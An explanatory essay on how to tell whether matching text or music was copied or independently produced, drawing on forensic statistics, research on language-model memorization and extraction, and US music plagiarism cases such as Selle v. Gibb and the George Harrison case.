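# Distinguishing copying from independent generation in model outputs

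## What has to be shown before a match counts as copying

A large language model is a computer program that writes text after training on an enormous collection of existing text. Its output sometimes matches existing text, such as a page of a novel or the answer to an exam question. The model may have copied, meaning it drew on that particular text, either directly or through whatever training left behind in it. Or it may have generated the words independently, without drawing on that text at all. The difference matters to an author with a lawsuit, and to anyone who wants to know whether a model's high exam score reflects ability or having seen the answers, or whether a model that describes a dangerous procedure is reciting it or could work it out.

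Long before language models existed, courts in music plagiarism trials had to decide whether one songwriter had taken a tune from another, and forensic linguists compared texts to decide who wrote them. Much of the logic for judging what a match shows comes from their work and from forensic science more widely, and the arithmetic involved is simple but easy to get wrong.

### Three explanations

Copying is the pupil who takes down a neighbour's homework sentence by sentence.

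A common source is a third work or a shared convention from which both matching works took the same material. For example, two neighbours who have never seen each other's recipes might bring identical banana bread to a street party because both used the recipe on the back of the same brand of flour.

Coincidence needs no link of any kind. Two couples who have never met each name their dog Biscuit.

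Two bakers' recipes can match by coincidence or because both bakers took the recipe from the same flour bag. In either case, neither baker copied the other. A longer match makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't make a common source less likely, because both bakers could have taken two pages from the bag as easily as two lines.

US copyright law uses nearly the same list. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), an amateur songwriter accused the Bee Gees of taking "How Deep Is Your Love" from one of his songs, and lost. The judges wrote that two works may be identical in every detail without infringement if the second author worked independently or if both authors took the material from an older work in the public domain. *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* explains the second defence: if both parties took a passage from the same earlier work, the plaintiff cannot complain about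 its reuse because it was never the plaintiff's original expression.

Whether somebody copied is also separate from whether the copying broke the law. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a case about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit treated "copying" and "unlawful appropriation" as two components that a plaintiff must prove. Only copying, the factual component, matters for deciding where a model's output came from.

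### Why similarity alone cannot decide

All three explanations predict similarity. Two outputs can be equally similar whether one was copied from the other or both drew on a common source, so comparing them in more detail will not show which happened. An investigator needs two further things.

One requirement is access, a chance to have encountered the earlier work, without which copying is impossible. The judges in the Bee Gees case gave the example of a composer who keeps a song under lock and key. However closely a stranger's song matched it, it would be "logically impossible" to infer that the stranger had heard it. But access doesn't prove copying. Most people who write about a sad prince have had access to *Hamlet*, and that proves very little about where any given line came from.

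A match also has to be compared with a baseline, which is how often, or how strongly, works known to be independent match each other. In the Bee Gees case, the songwriter's expert, a music professor, counted the shared notes and testified that the two songs could not have been written independently. He had never before done a comparative analysis of two popular songs. The evidence also included a tape that set passages of the two songs among others, including a Lennon and McCartney tune and Beethoven's Fifth, and the judges heard at least superficial similarities among them all. The expert did not testify about the tape. According to the opinion that Cronin reproduces, popular songs are short and tend to build on a basic theme, so the court particularly needed to know how unusual these similarities were. A count of shared notes can't show that without a similar count for unrelated songs.

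### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Forensic scientists combine similarity and baseline in a single number, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the evidence if there was copying, divided by its probability if there was not:

LR = P(evidence | copying) / P(evidence | no copying)

The vertical bar means "given". In disputes about authorship, the two hypotheses are that the suspect wrote the text and that the suspect did not. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the UK's Forensic Science Regulator both endorse the method, according to the Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science, which publishes a guide to it for non-statisticians.

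Suppose two essays share the phrase "at the end of the day". If one writer copied the other, the phrase would certainly appear in both. If a third of independent essays contain it anyway, the match is only three times as likely with copying as without it, which is weak evidence. A match on an odd twelve-word sentence that only one independent essay in a million would contain is a million times as likely with copying.

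The probability of a match without copying has to include the chance that both writers used a common source. Suppose pure coincidence would produce the same unusual sentence once in a billion times, but there is a 1% chance that both writers used the same source, which would certainly produce it. The probability of the match without copying is then about 1 in 100, so the match is about 100 times as likely with copying as without it. That ratio stays about the same however long the shared passage is. Quoting odds of a billion to one in such a case assumes that no common source exists.

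The likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should move an opinion. Where the opinion ends up depends on where it began, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds of copying after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

If a test flags 80% of copies and 5% of independent works, its false-negative rate (the share of copies it misses) is 20%, and its false-positive rate (the share of independent works it wrongly flags) is 5%. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If ten of 100 works are copies, the odds that a given work is a copy are 1 to 9 before the test and 16 to 9 after a flag, which is a probability of 64%. If ten of 1,000 works are copies, the odds after a flag are 16 to 99, which is a probability of about 14%.

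| | 10 copies among 100 works | 10 copies among 1,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Independent works flagged | 4.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

The same test still has a likelihood ratio of 16, but copies are now rarer, so most of the works it flags are not copies.

In the larger collection above, a flagged work has a 14% chance of being a copy, even though the test flags only 5% of independent works. Concluding from the 5% figure that the chance is 95% confuses the probability that an independent work is flagged with the probability that a flagged work is independent. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, although *The Prosecutor’s Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defence attorneys have used it too.

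Error rates like these have to come from trials where the organisers know the right answers. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. For bullets, they estimated a false-positive rate of 0.656% and a false-negative rate of 2.87%. A limited number of examiners made most of the mistakes, so the average may be a poor guide to the error rate of the particular examiner who testifies. Similarly, a software detector's error rate on news articles may not hold for poems.

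Many comparison methods produce a similarity score, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which should not be read as a likelihood ratio or a probability. Converting the score into either one requires calibration, which Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain with weather forecasts in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that get a 70% forecast. If it rains on only 60% of them, the forecasts overstate the chance of rain, though they may still rank wet days above dry ones. To calibrate an authorship score, an analyst needs pairs of texts already known to be by the same author or by different authors, ideally ones that resemble the disputed texts. Similar texts are hard to find when the disputed text is, for instance, a threatening letter.

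### Searching a large collection makes coincidences likely

The discussion so far assumed that the investigator started with a single pair of works. When the investigator found the pair by searching, as is often the case, the number of comparisons matters as much as the quality of the match.

If unrelated works match by chance with probability 1 in 100,000, a single match looks damning. A million comparisons will produce about ten such matches with no copying anywhere. More generally, if each comparison has a probability e of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in n comparisons is

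1 − (1 − e)^n

If each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one false match in a million independent comparisons is above 99.99%. In *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) calculated how many comparisons an examiner can make before the risk of a false match passes 10%. The limit is about 10,500 comparisons at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and five at 2%, the pooled error rate from three studies of marks on bullets and firing pins.

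The main example is a forensic examination that involves a search nobody notices. To find out whether a particular tool cut a piece of wire, an examiner slides the wire along a test cut until the scratches line up best. With a 15 mm blade, a 2 mm wire and two cutting edges, this involves at least 15 comparisons. At a 2% error rate per comparison, the chance of a false match is 26%. Software that tries every alignment at fine resolution makes around 40,000 comparisons. These overlap heavily, so the calculation behind the 26% figure does not apply to them directly, and 40,000 is an upper bound on the number of independent comparisons. The same problem arises when someone compares a sentence from a model's output with a large body of text to find the closest passage.

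A larger collection is also more likely to contain a close match by coincidence. The FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombing partly because the fingerprint database was so large that a search could find an unusually close print from the wrong person. Vanderplas and colleagues want examiners to report how many items they searched, how many results the search returned and how many of those they examined by hand. Anyone who alleges copying based on a search should report the same information.

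However, the prevalent view in the long debate over DNA databases is that a search tends to strengthen the case against the person who matches, according to *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings*. This is because the search rules out other people. Suppose that one of a million people left a trace, that the true source always matches, and that an innocent person matches with probability 1 in 100,000. If one person is tested at random and matches, about ten of the others would match too, so the chance that this person is the source is about 1 in 11. If all million are tested and only one matches, that person must be the source.

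That reasoning is sound for blood at a crime scene because somebody must have left it, but a passage of text need not come from any earlier work. Ruling out every other book in the library makes the one matching book a more likely source than the others, but it doesn't make coincidence any less likely. The pessimistic arithmetic therefore usually applies to text.

### How a language model produces and reproduces text

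A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the model predicts its training text well. Given some opening text (the prompt), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after the word "Harry", "Potter" and "Truman" each have some probability (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The procedure may draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt yields different outputs on different runs, or it may always take the most probable token, which in principle yields the same output every time.

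The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so small differences in token probability compound. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the model will produce the exact passage about once in 10^15 attempts. If each has a probability of 0.99, it will do so about 60% of the time.

Memorization means that a model's weights encode a particular training text, and its sign is that the model gives that text unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time and only rarely on the other faces. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce memorized training text in its output. It matters because researchers mostly cannot find a memorized passage by inspecting the weights and have to infer it from what the model generates.

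Judging whether a model reproduces a passage unusually often requires a baseline. A competent model will finish "the cat sat on the" correctly whether or not it was trained on a particular book containing the phrase. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia articles, one model reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so a ten-token match is poor evidence of memorization. For 50-token endings, the rate on unseen text was close to zero.

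Membership in the training data serves the same role as access. A model cannot have memorized a text that was not in its training data, just as a songwriter cannot copy a song they have never heard. Like access, membership is not always clear-cut. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted from a training set the 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. For every such passage they traced in the original training data, they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as members, much as a songwriter who has heard only a cover version has still had access to the song.

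A model can also gain access to a text without training on it. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt, the model has access to it for as long as that conversation lasts.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI copying often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a text was in the training data, whether the model memorized it, and whether a particular output came from that memory.

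Proving that a book was in a model's training data proves only access, because a model can be trained on a book without memorizing it. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of Meta's Llama models. When Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the novel's first few sentences, the model continued with a different but plausible story that included some of Kadrey's characters but no near-verbatim stretch of his text. When they did the same with the first *Harry Potter* book, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book.

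A failed extraction attempt also doesn't show that the model memorized nothing, let alone that the text was absent from its training data. A different prompt might have worked. Some passages are also far more probable than any comparable unseen text, yet still far too improbable to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if a passage has a probability of 1 in 10^21, which is in this range, a user sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. An extraction test therefore has a false-negative rate that can't be determined from the test alone.

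Even a perfect match with a training text may not come from memorization. Cooper and colleagues gave a model passages to repeat, some from its training data and some not, and it repeated both equally well because it was copying from the prompt. Memorization can also explain a match with a text that was never in the training data. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, came out after Llama 3.1's training ended, so the model cannot have copied it. The model still assigns high probabilities to some of its passages because the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model could have memorized.

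A long enough match can settle all three questions together. If a model produces pages of a novel from a one-line prompt, and never does so for comparable novels it hasn't seen, then the text (or a near-duplicate) was in the training data, the model memorized it, and the output came from that memory. US courts reason similarly when they accept "striking" similarity in place of missing proof of access. Short outputs don't support this inference. A model that answers "42" to an exam question may have seen the answer, worked it out, or seen it and worked it out anyway, and the output is the same in each case.

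## Music plagiarism trials: access, similarity and independent creation

US copyright law forbids copying a song, but a composer who arrives at the same tune without having heard it has infringed nothing and in theory gets a copyright too, as M. Fletcher Reynolds explains in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*. Lawyers call this independent creation. By contrast, a patent holder can sue an inventor who has never heard of the patent. Because independent creation is a complete defence in copyright, a music trial can depend entirely on whether one song was copied from the other or merely resembles it.

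Hardly anybody watches a plagiarist at work, so the courts needed rules for inferring copying from what they could observe.

### Copying comes first, taking too much comes later

Courts treat copying and unlawful appropriation separately, as in the Led Zeppelin case. The usual framework for proving each comes from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed a songwriter named Arnstein to take Cole Porter to trial. Musicians may testify about copying and analyze the songs. Appropriation depends on whether the defendant took so much of what pleases ordinary listeners that he took something belonging to the plaintiff. Musical experts' opinions don't count on that question, because the judges reasoned that neither man's songs were meant for experts.

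A defendant can admit copying, but few do, so the plaintiff usually has to show both access and similarity. No amount of access proves copying if the songs have nothing in common. A plaintiff with no evidence of access must show similarities so striking that the two composers could not have reached the same result independently. In Arnstein v. Porter, the appeal judges played records of the songs and decided that the similarities could not prove copying by themselves, but that together with access they could persuade a jury to rule out coincidence. More than a million copies of one of Arnstein's songs had sold, so Porter might well have heard it. Arnstein also claimed that Porter had "stooges" follow him, which the judges found fantastic, but they wanted a jury to decide whom to believe.

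In Bayesian terms, access helps set the prior odds of copying, and the degree of similarity between the songs then raises or lowers those odds. A likelihood ratio cannot determine whether the defendant took too much, because that is a question of law and taste.

### How much access is enough

A plaintiff can show access by tracing a chain of events from the song to the defendant, or by showing that the song was so widespread that the defendant probably came across it. Courts require a reasonable possibility of access, not just a bare one, and nobody has found a number that separates the two. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, discusses examples in *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press* (2025). Sales of 17,000 copies were too few in one case, while local sales of 50,000 yards of patterned fabric over four years were enough in another.

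In *Ambrosetti*, Vincent Ambrosetti alleges that the British composer Bernadette Farrell copied his 1980 hymn "Emmanuel" in her 1993 hymn "Christ Be Our Light". Farrell had attended a 1988 convention of church musicians at which Ambrosetti performed his song. The head of her publishing company, whom she later married, had attended another such convention in 1985. Both deny going to Ambrosetti's performances. The court held that a jury could still find a reasonable possibility of access because the conventions were small and served a small musical community. It also held that saturation within that community would count toward access even if the general public had never heard the song.

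The internet makes access harder to judge, since almost anybody could have seen almost anything posted there. According to *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Debevoise, the Ninth Circuit in 2025 tightened what plaintiffs must allege about access in the age of social media algorithms. Similarly, the fact that a text was online is weak evidence that it was in a model's training data.

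For years the Ninth Circuit also had an "inverse ratio" rule, under which strong evidence of access lowered how much similarity a plaintiff had to show. It abandoned the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, which it now summarises as holding that a high degree of access does not justify a lower standard of proof for substantial similarity.

The old inverse ratio rule, which required less similarity when there was stronger proof of access, was partly right. A modest resemblance is more likely to come from copying if the defendant owned the record than if they had never heard of the band. But substantial similarity is also the test for whether the defendant took too much, and how often someone heard a song has no bearing on how much of it they took. Taken to its limit, the rule would also have let the owner of a song that everybody knows sue over almost no resemblance.

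### When similarity stands in for access

Courts repeatedly define striking similarity as similarity that "can only be explained by copying", and not by coincidence, independent creation or a common source. This is a much stronger claim than saying two songs sound remarkably alike. How unusual the matching notes are matters more than how many there are. A shared intricate passage or unexpected break in the metre is stronger evidence of copying than a shared simple passage.

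Courts disagree about whether striking similarity is enough to prove access without other evidence. The Ninth Circuit lets a plaintiff proceed on striking similarity alone. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the Seventh Circuit required at least some other evidence that the song could have reached the defendant. Cronin, who annotates the opinion, notes that other courts and writers have criticised this requirement as potentially too hard on plaintiffs. In *Nash v. CBS, Inc* (1989), a trial court in the same circuit said it was still unclear how far striking similarity reduces the burden of proving access.

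The critics have the stronger argument about evidence, because a close enough match can show that copying is likely even when nobody has found out how the defendant heard the song. Suppose the odds that the defendant heard and copied the song are 1 to 10,000 before anyone compares the two, and the match is a million times as likely with copying as without it. The odds after the comparison are 100 to 1 in favour of copying. Similarity counts for nothing only if access was impossible. The Seventh Circuit's example of a song kept under lock and key therefore works only if it is certain that the defendant could not have heard the song. A bar-for-bar match with a locked manuscript would lead most people to question whether it had been secure.

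The hard part is justifying a figure like a million. The Bee Gees trial shows how little a court may have to go on.

### Selle v. Gibb

Ronald Selle was an Illinois antique dealer with a master's degree in music education who wrote songs and played in a small local band. He composed "Let It End" in a day in 1975, played it in public two or three times around Chicago, and sent it to eleven recording and publishing companies. Eight returned it and three never replied. In 1978 he was working in his yard when he heard "How Deep Is Your Love" on a teenage neighbour's cassette and thought he recognised his own music with different words.

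Selle could not connect the Bee Gees with any of the companies, so his case depended on striking similarity. His expert, Arrand Parsons, had taught at Northwestern University since 1946. Parsons prepared a set of printed cards for each juror, showing the opening phrases of the two melodies one above the other. Clear plastic overlays marked the matching notes in red and joined them with numbered red arrows. Other cards did the same for rhythm and for the closing phrases. Parsons went through the pitch cards note by note, playing the examples on the courtroom piano.

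| Passage | Selle's song | Bee Gees' song | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening eight bars, pitch | 34 notes | 40 notes | 24 |
| Opening eight bars, rhythm | 35 impulses | 40 impulses | 30 |
| Last four bars, pitch | not given | not given | 14 |
| Last four bars, rhythm | 14 impulses | 14 impulses | 11 |

These figures come from the appeal court's opinion. Selle's lawyer had promised the jury 35 rhythm matches in the opening bars, according to Reynolds, but the overlays had only 30 arrows.

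In Selle's opening, 71% of the notes matched, as did 60% of those in the Bee Gees'. These 24 matches were not independent, though the arrows made them look that way. Selle's opening repeats a short musical figure at successively higher pitches, a device called a sequence. The Bee Gees' lawyer, Robert Osterberg, suggested to Selle that once a composer has the figure and decides to repeat it this way, the later notes follow mechanically. Two songwriters who hit on the same figure and treat it the same way will therefore produce many further matches. Selle answered that a sequence was only one option among many, and that choosing a rising or a falling one was itself creative. That is fair, but it adds only a couple of choices to the number of coincidences.

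Osterberg then named eighteen Bee Gees albums, asking after each whether Parsons had listened to it, and each time Parsons said no. Parsons then admitted that he did not know whether popular songs are generally very similar to one another. His assignment, he said, had been to compare these two melodies. Nobody had told the jury how many arrows there would be if two unrelated ballads were laid out on cards in the same way.

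Parsons also would not say that the Bee Gees had copied. He insisted that their song could not have come into being without Selle's, but when Osterberg asked whether copying was the only way it could have come about, he stood by his earlier answer that he "wouldn't know". He had not addressed the possibility that both songs took the material from a common source, which could include the Bee Gees' own earlier songs.

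Selle's lawyer played a short excerpt in court and asked Maurice Gibb to identify it. Gibb said it was from "How Deep Is Your Love", but it was from Selle's song, "Let It End". The mistake helped Selle at trial. But the excerpt was a bare melody, as Cronin points out, so the mistake confirms that the tunes are alike and is no evidence that Gibb had ever heard Selle's.

The Bee Gees' main evidence was a tape of a session in January 1977 at a château outside Paris. They did not read or write music, and composed by humming and singing with a recorder running while somebody played along. On the tape, the brothers gradually work out the melody while a keyboard player follows them. People who had been in the room confirmed the story. However, the tape doesn't seem to include the start of the process, and Reynolds thinks it is feeble evidence in any case because composing happens in the mind. A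 recording of somebody trying out a phrase can't show where the phrase came from.

Osterberg had his own experts in court but decided not to call them. He suspected that the judge already thought Parsons's testimony inadequate. If the defence experts testified, Selle could call a second expert in reply, who might provide what Parsons's testimony lacked.

The jury found for Selle, but the judge, George Leighton, set the verdict aside, which a judge can do when the evidence cannot support it. Leighton reasoned that Selle had offered only speculation about access, while no one had contradicted the witnesses to the composing session. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 1984 and added that Parsons's testimony had not established striking similarity either.

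The judges were right to reject the jury's verdict, because there was no baseline for how often the matches marked by the red arrows occur in independently written songs. The weaker part of Leighton's reasoning is the weight he gave to the composing session, as the earlier case against George Harrison shows.

### Copying without knowing it

George Harrison released "My Sweet Lord" in 1970. The owner of "He's So Fine", a song the Chiffons recorded in 1962, sued, and the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled against Harrison in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976).

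Both songs consist mainly of the same two short phrases. "He's So Fine" has the first phrase four times and then the second four times. "My Sweet Lord" has the first four times and the second three times, followed by a passage about as long as the missing repetition. Neither phrase was new, but all the experts agreed that the pattern was highly unusual, and Harrison's own expert, Harold Barlow, said he had never come across it elsewhere. Both songs also have a grace note, a very short ornamental note, in the second repetition of the second phrase, and their harmonies are identical.

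Access was clear because "He's So Fine" had spent five weeks at number one in the United States and seven weeks among the top hits in England, where the Beatles were at one point above it in the charts.

Harrison said he had slipped away from a press conference in Copenhagen and started playing two alternating chords, fitting "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. Friends joined in, and the tune took its final form about a week later in a London studio, where the singer Billy Preston was recording it. Harrison couldn't remember who had come up with the grace note. After questioning him for forty pages of transcript, the judge concluded that he had not copied deliberately. The judge believed Harrison had tried different combinations of notes until one pleased him, and that it pleased him because his subconscious "knew it already had worked" in a song he did not consciously remember. The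 judge still held that this was infringement.

No judge can inspect a composer's subconscious, so this account of Harrison's mind is a guess. The finding that he copied has better support, because the earlier song was very famous and an experienced expert had never seen its arrangement of notes elsewhere. Selle had neither a famous song nor expert evidence that its arrangement of notes was so unusual.

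If the judge was right, a composer can give an honest and detailed account of writing a song and still have copied it. That would seriously weaken the Bee Gees' tape as evidence of independent creation. A tape of Harrison's studio session would presumably have captured musicians trying things out and settling on what they liked, and a listener could easily have mistaken this for independent creation. Selle's lawyers suggested that the Bee Gees had copied subconsciously, but they could not support the claim without showing access.

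This idea of copying applies fairly well to language models, because it requires neither intention nor awareness. Since a model could copy without being aware of it, its explanation of how it reached an answer is weak evidence about where the answer came from.

### What a forensic musicologist does

The experts in these cases, called forensic musicologists, transcribe both songs, line them up, and search earlier music for the features the songs share. They then judge whether copying is needed to explain the shared features they did not find in earlier music.

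Even writing out the notes involves a choice. Parsons worked from sheet music that someone else prepared after the Bee Gees finished composing. In Harrison's case, the grace note is in Preston's recording, but Harrison dropped it from his own recording and the later sheet music. An analyst who used that sheet music would have missed one of the most telling details.

The analyst has more freedom in lining up the songs than the red arrows suggest. Parsons counted pitches that matched at or near the same point in the rhythm, and the more loosely "near" is defined, the more matches appear between unrelated songs. An examiner who slides a wire along a test cut until the scratches fit has the same problem. Reynolds writes that "any child who has learned to read music" could draw the arrows. He wants experts to analyse each song separately before comparing them, so that their reading of one doesn't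 influence how they divide up the other. He also wants them to compare what the notes do in the melody as well as which notes they are.

The search of earlier music, which lawyers call prior art, is the closest thing a trial has to a baseline. It can reveal a source common to both songs. According to Cronin, the defendant in *Heim v. Universal* (1946) argued that both songs drew on Dvořák's "Humoresque", which anyone was free to use, and the court's majority accepted this as one reason to reject the claim. An older work can also help a defendant who never used it. According to *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, a 1936 decision, a denial of copying "becomes more plausible" if other available material would have served just as well.

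The search can also show that the shared features are simply common. A part-owner of the royalties to Marvin Gaye's "Let's Get It On" sued Ed Sheeran over "Thinking Out Loud", which has a similar four-chord progression and changes chords in a similar syncopated rhythm. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in November 2024. According to Justia's case summary, the combination was too unoriginal to protect, and well-known songs had used it before Gaye's. In March 2025 a New York judge dismissed a claim against Dua Lipa's "Levitating" on similar grounds, pointing to comparable melodies in Mozart, Rossini and the Bee Gees' "Stayin' Alive", as ComingSoon's *Dua Lipa Levitating Lawsuit* reports.

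These rulings settle what a songwriter can own. A common chord progression is almost no evidence for or against copying, because the result would sound much the same whether Sheeran took it from Gaye, took it from an earlier song or had no particular source.

A search for earlier works can also find only partial matches. Farrell's side found earlier works with pitch sequences like those in the two hymns, but argued that these works sounded different because of their rhythm and metre. The Ninth Circuit thought this argument helped Ambrosetti, whose expert agreed that the older works sounded different and said that the two hymns sounded alike. Nobody had produced an earlier work that combined all the features the hymns shared.

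That expert, Lawrence Ferrara, listed 23 similarities. Some were ordinary, such as the key of E minor and a four-note sequence common in church music. His argument rested on how the similarities combined over several consecutive phrases, and he said it was rare to find two melodies so similar for so long. This was better than what Parsons offered, because Ferrara at least addressed how unusual the match was. But he based that judgment on long experience, not on a count. Finding three earlier songs with a feature shows that the feature exists, but not whether it appears in three songs or thirty thousand. Finding none may mean that none exist or that the searcher stopped too soon, and in a lawsuit each searcher works for a side that wants a particular answer.

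Differences between the songs don't resolve the matter either. The court said a jury could take them as a sign that Farrell worked independently or that she had altered Ambrosetti's tune to hide the copying. Such differences are weak evidence unless someone can identify which kinds result from disguise but not from independent work. The judges acknowledged that they had no well-defined standard for when similarity becomes striking. Reynolds proposes a demanding standard for popular music, under which an expert who has no evidence of access should hesitate to call a similarity striking unless the second song reproduces a substantial portion of the first almost without interruption.

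### Why verdicts give no error rate

We can't tell from decades of trials how often this procedure gets the wrong answer, because a verdict seldom reveals whether anybody copied.

Selle lost because his evidence was too weak, which doesn't establish that the Bee Gees wrote their melody unaided. The Sheeran ruling didn't need to settle where Sheeran got his chords. The tattoo artist Kat Von D admittedly based a portrait of Miles Davis on a photographer's copyrighted picture, so it would be wrong to classify her case as "independent", even though a jury found no infringement. The Ninth Circuit upheld that verdict in January 2026, as the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman reports in *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*.

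Judges and juries also disagree about the same songs, which shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. A jury awarded $2.8 million over an eight-note figure in Katy Perry's "Dark Horse", but the trial judge threw out the award and the Ninth Circuit affirmed, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Victory Is in Katy Perry's Veins*. The trial judge in the case over Sam Smith's "Dancing with a Stranger" dismissed the claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in April 2025 and stressed the jury's role in assessing similarity, as Naraghi explains in *Ninth Circuit Revives Copyright Suit Over Sam Smith's Dancing with a Stranger*.

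Courts also decide cases without some of the known evidence. Ambrosetti says that he gave Farrell's publisher a copy of "Emmanuel" in 1985 and sent another in 1986, and he has two letters from the publisher acknowledging that music had arrived. He disclosed the letters after the deadline, so the judge excluded them and the argument based on them. That may be fair to the defendants, but it removes what could be the best evidence of access in the case. Osterberg's decision not to have his experts testify was also sensible, but it didn't help anyone trying to learn what happened in 1977.

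Estimating a false-positive rate requires pairs of songs known to be independent. Trials mostly supply pairs whose origin is disputed, and only those disputes that someone thought worth litigating. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, warn that court decisions may contain errors and selection bias. An algorithm's agreement with the courts therefore measures how well it predicts verdicts rather than how well it detects copying.

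## Melody-comparison algorithms and listeners tested against court verdicts

Selle's expert counted matching notes by hand for two songs. A computer can quickly make the same count for thousands of undisputed songs, which would supply the baseline that the Bee Gees trial lacked. Since 2009, researchers have used similar programs to score the melodies in old court cases and checked whether the high scores belong to the songs that courts found infringing.

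### Percent melodic identity

The simplest of these measures, percent melodic identity, uses a technique from molecular genetics for lining up two sequences. An analyst writes out both melodies, moves them into the same key and gives every note the same length, which throws away the rhythm. A program then lines up the two strings of notes and may leave gaps where one melody has a note that the other lacks. It looks for the alignment with the best total when matches earn credit and mismatches and gaps cost something. Yuan and colleagues give the formula as

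PMI = 100 × ID / ((L1 + L2) / 2)

where ID is the number of identical notes in the alignment, and L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two melodies.

Take two invented melodies, C D E G A G E C and C E G G D C. The best alignment puts two gaps in the shorter one:

| First melody | C | D | E | G | A | G | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second melody | C | – | E | G | – | G | D | C |
| Match? | yes | gap | yes | yes | gap | yes | no | yes |

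Five notes match and the melodies average seven notes, so the score is 5/7, or 71%. If the notes were compared position by position, without gaps, only two would match. Alignment therefore detects a resemblance that a couple of added notes would otherwise hide. It also finds more matches between unrelated tunes, because it tries many alignments and keeps the best, as an examiner does when sliding a wire along a test cut.

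All five matching notes are C, E or G, the notes of the C major chord, which many tunes in C use heavily. The formula scores these matches the same as five matches in a sequence that hardly any other song contains.

### Giving rare patterns more weight

Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009), in *Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms*, dealt with this problem by asking how common each shared pattern is. They described a melody by its intervals, the distances in semitones from each note to the next, so the key makes no difference. They then cut the melody into short chains of intervals and looked up each chain in a database of 14,063 pop songs. The weight of a chain is

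weight = log(songs in the database / songs that contain the chain)

The idea comes from text search, where rare words are more informative than common ones. In slides about the work, Pendzich and Müllensiefen apply it to "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", two intervals at a time. The tune opens with a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones, a pair with a weight of 1.57. A repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones occurs three times in the tune but has a weight of only 0.16, because so many other songs contain it. A match on the first pair therefore counts nearly ten times as much as a match on the second.

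Their best results came from scores based on a theory of similarity by Amos Tversky, a psychologist. One version is

score = weight of shared patterns / (weight of shared patterns + weight of patterns found only in the plaintiff's song)

Suppose the plaintiff's song has three patterns. Half of all songs contain the first, half contain the second, and one song in 100 contains the third. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.69, 0.69 and 4.61. A defendant who shares the two common patterns scores 1.39 / 5.99, or 23%. A defendant who shares only the rare one scores 77%. A plain count of matches would have ranked the first defendant higher, with two matches to one.

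This version ignores anything that appears only in the defendant's song. That seems right, because adding three new verses to a copied chorus doesn't undo the copying. Pendzich and Müllensiefen concluded that courts also often use the plaintiff's song as the frame of reference.

The logarithm can also be justified with likelihood ratios. If a copyist always keeps a pattern, and a fraction p of independent songs contain it, a match on that pattern is 1/p times as likely with copying as without. For several independent patterns, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each pattern contributes log(1/p), which is its weight. But real patterns overlap and tend to occur together, so the sum overstates the evidence. Dividing by the total then turns the sum into a proportion, which would need calibration before anyone could read it as odds. A rare pattern that both songwriters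 took from the same obscure hymn also gets a high weight, because the weight depends on how common the pattern is in the database, not on where either writer found it.

### The scores against the verdicts

Müllensiefen and Pendzich tried their measures on 20 American cases, and the best one matched 18 of the verdicts. In 2018 Savage and colleagues tried percent melodic identity on the same 20 cases and matched 16. A 2020 study by Yuan and others used 17 cases, three of them Japanese. It tested percent melodic identity and Musly, a program that compares the timbre and rhythm of recordings, and each matched 12 verdicts.

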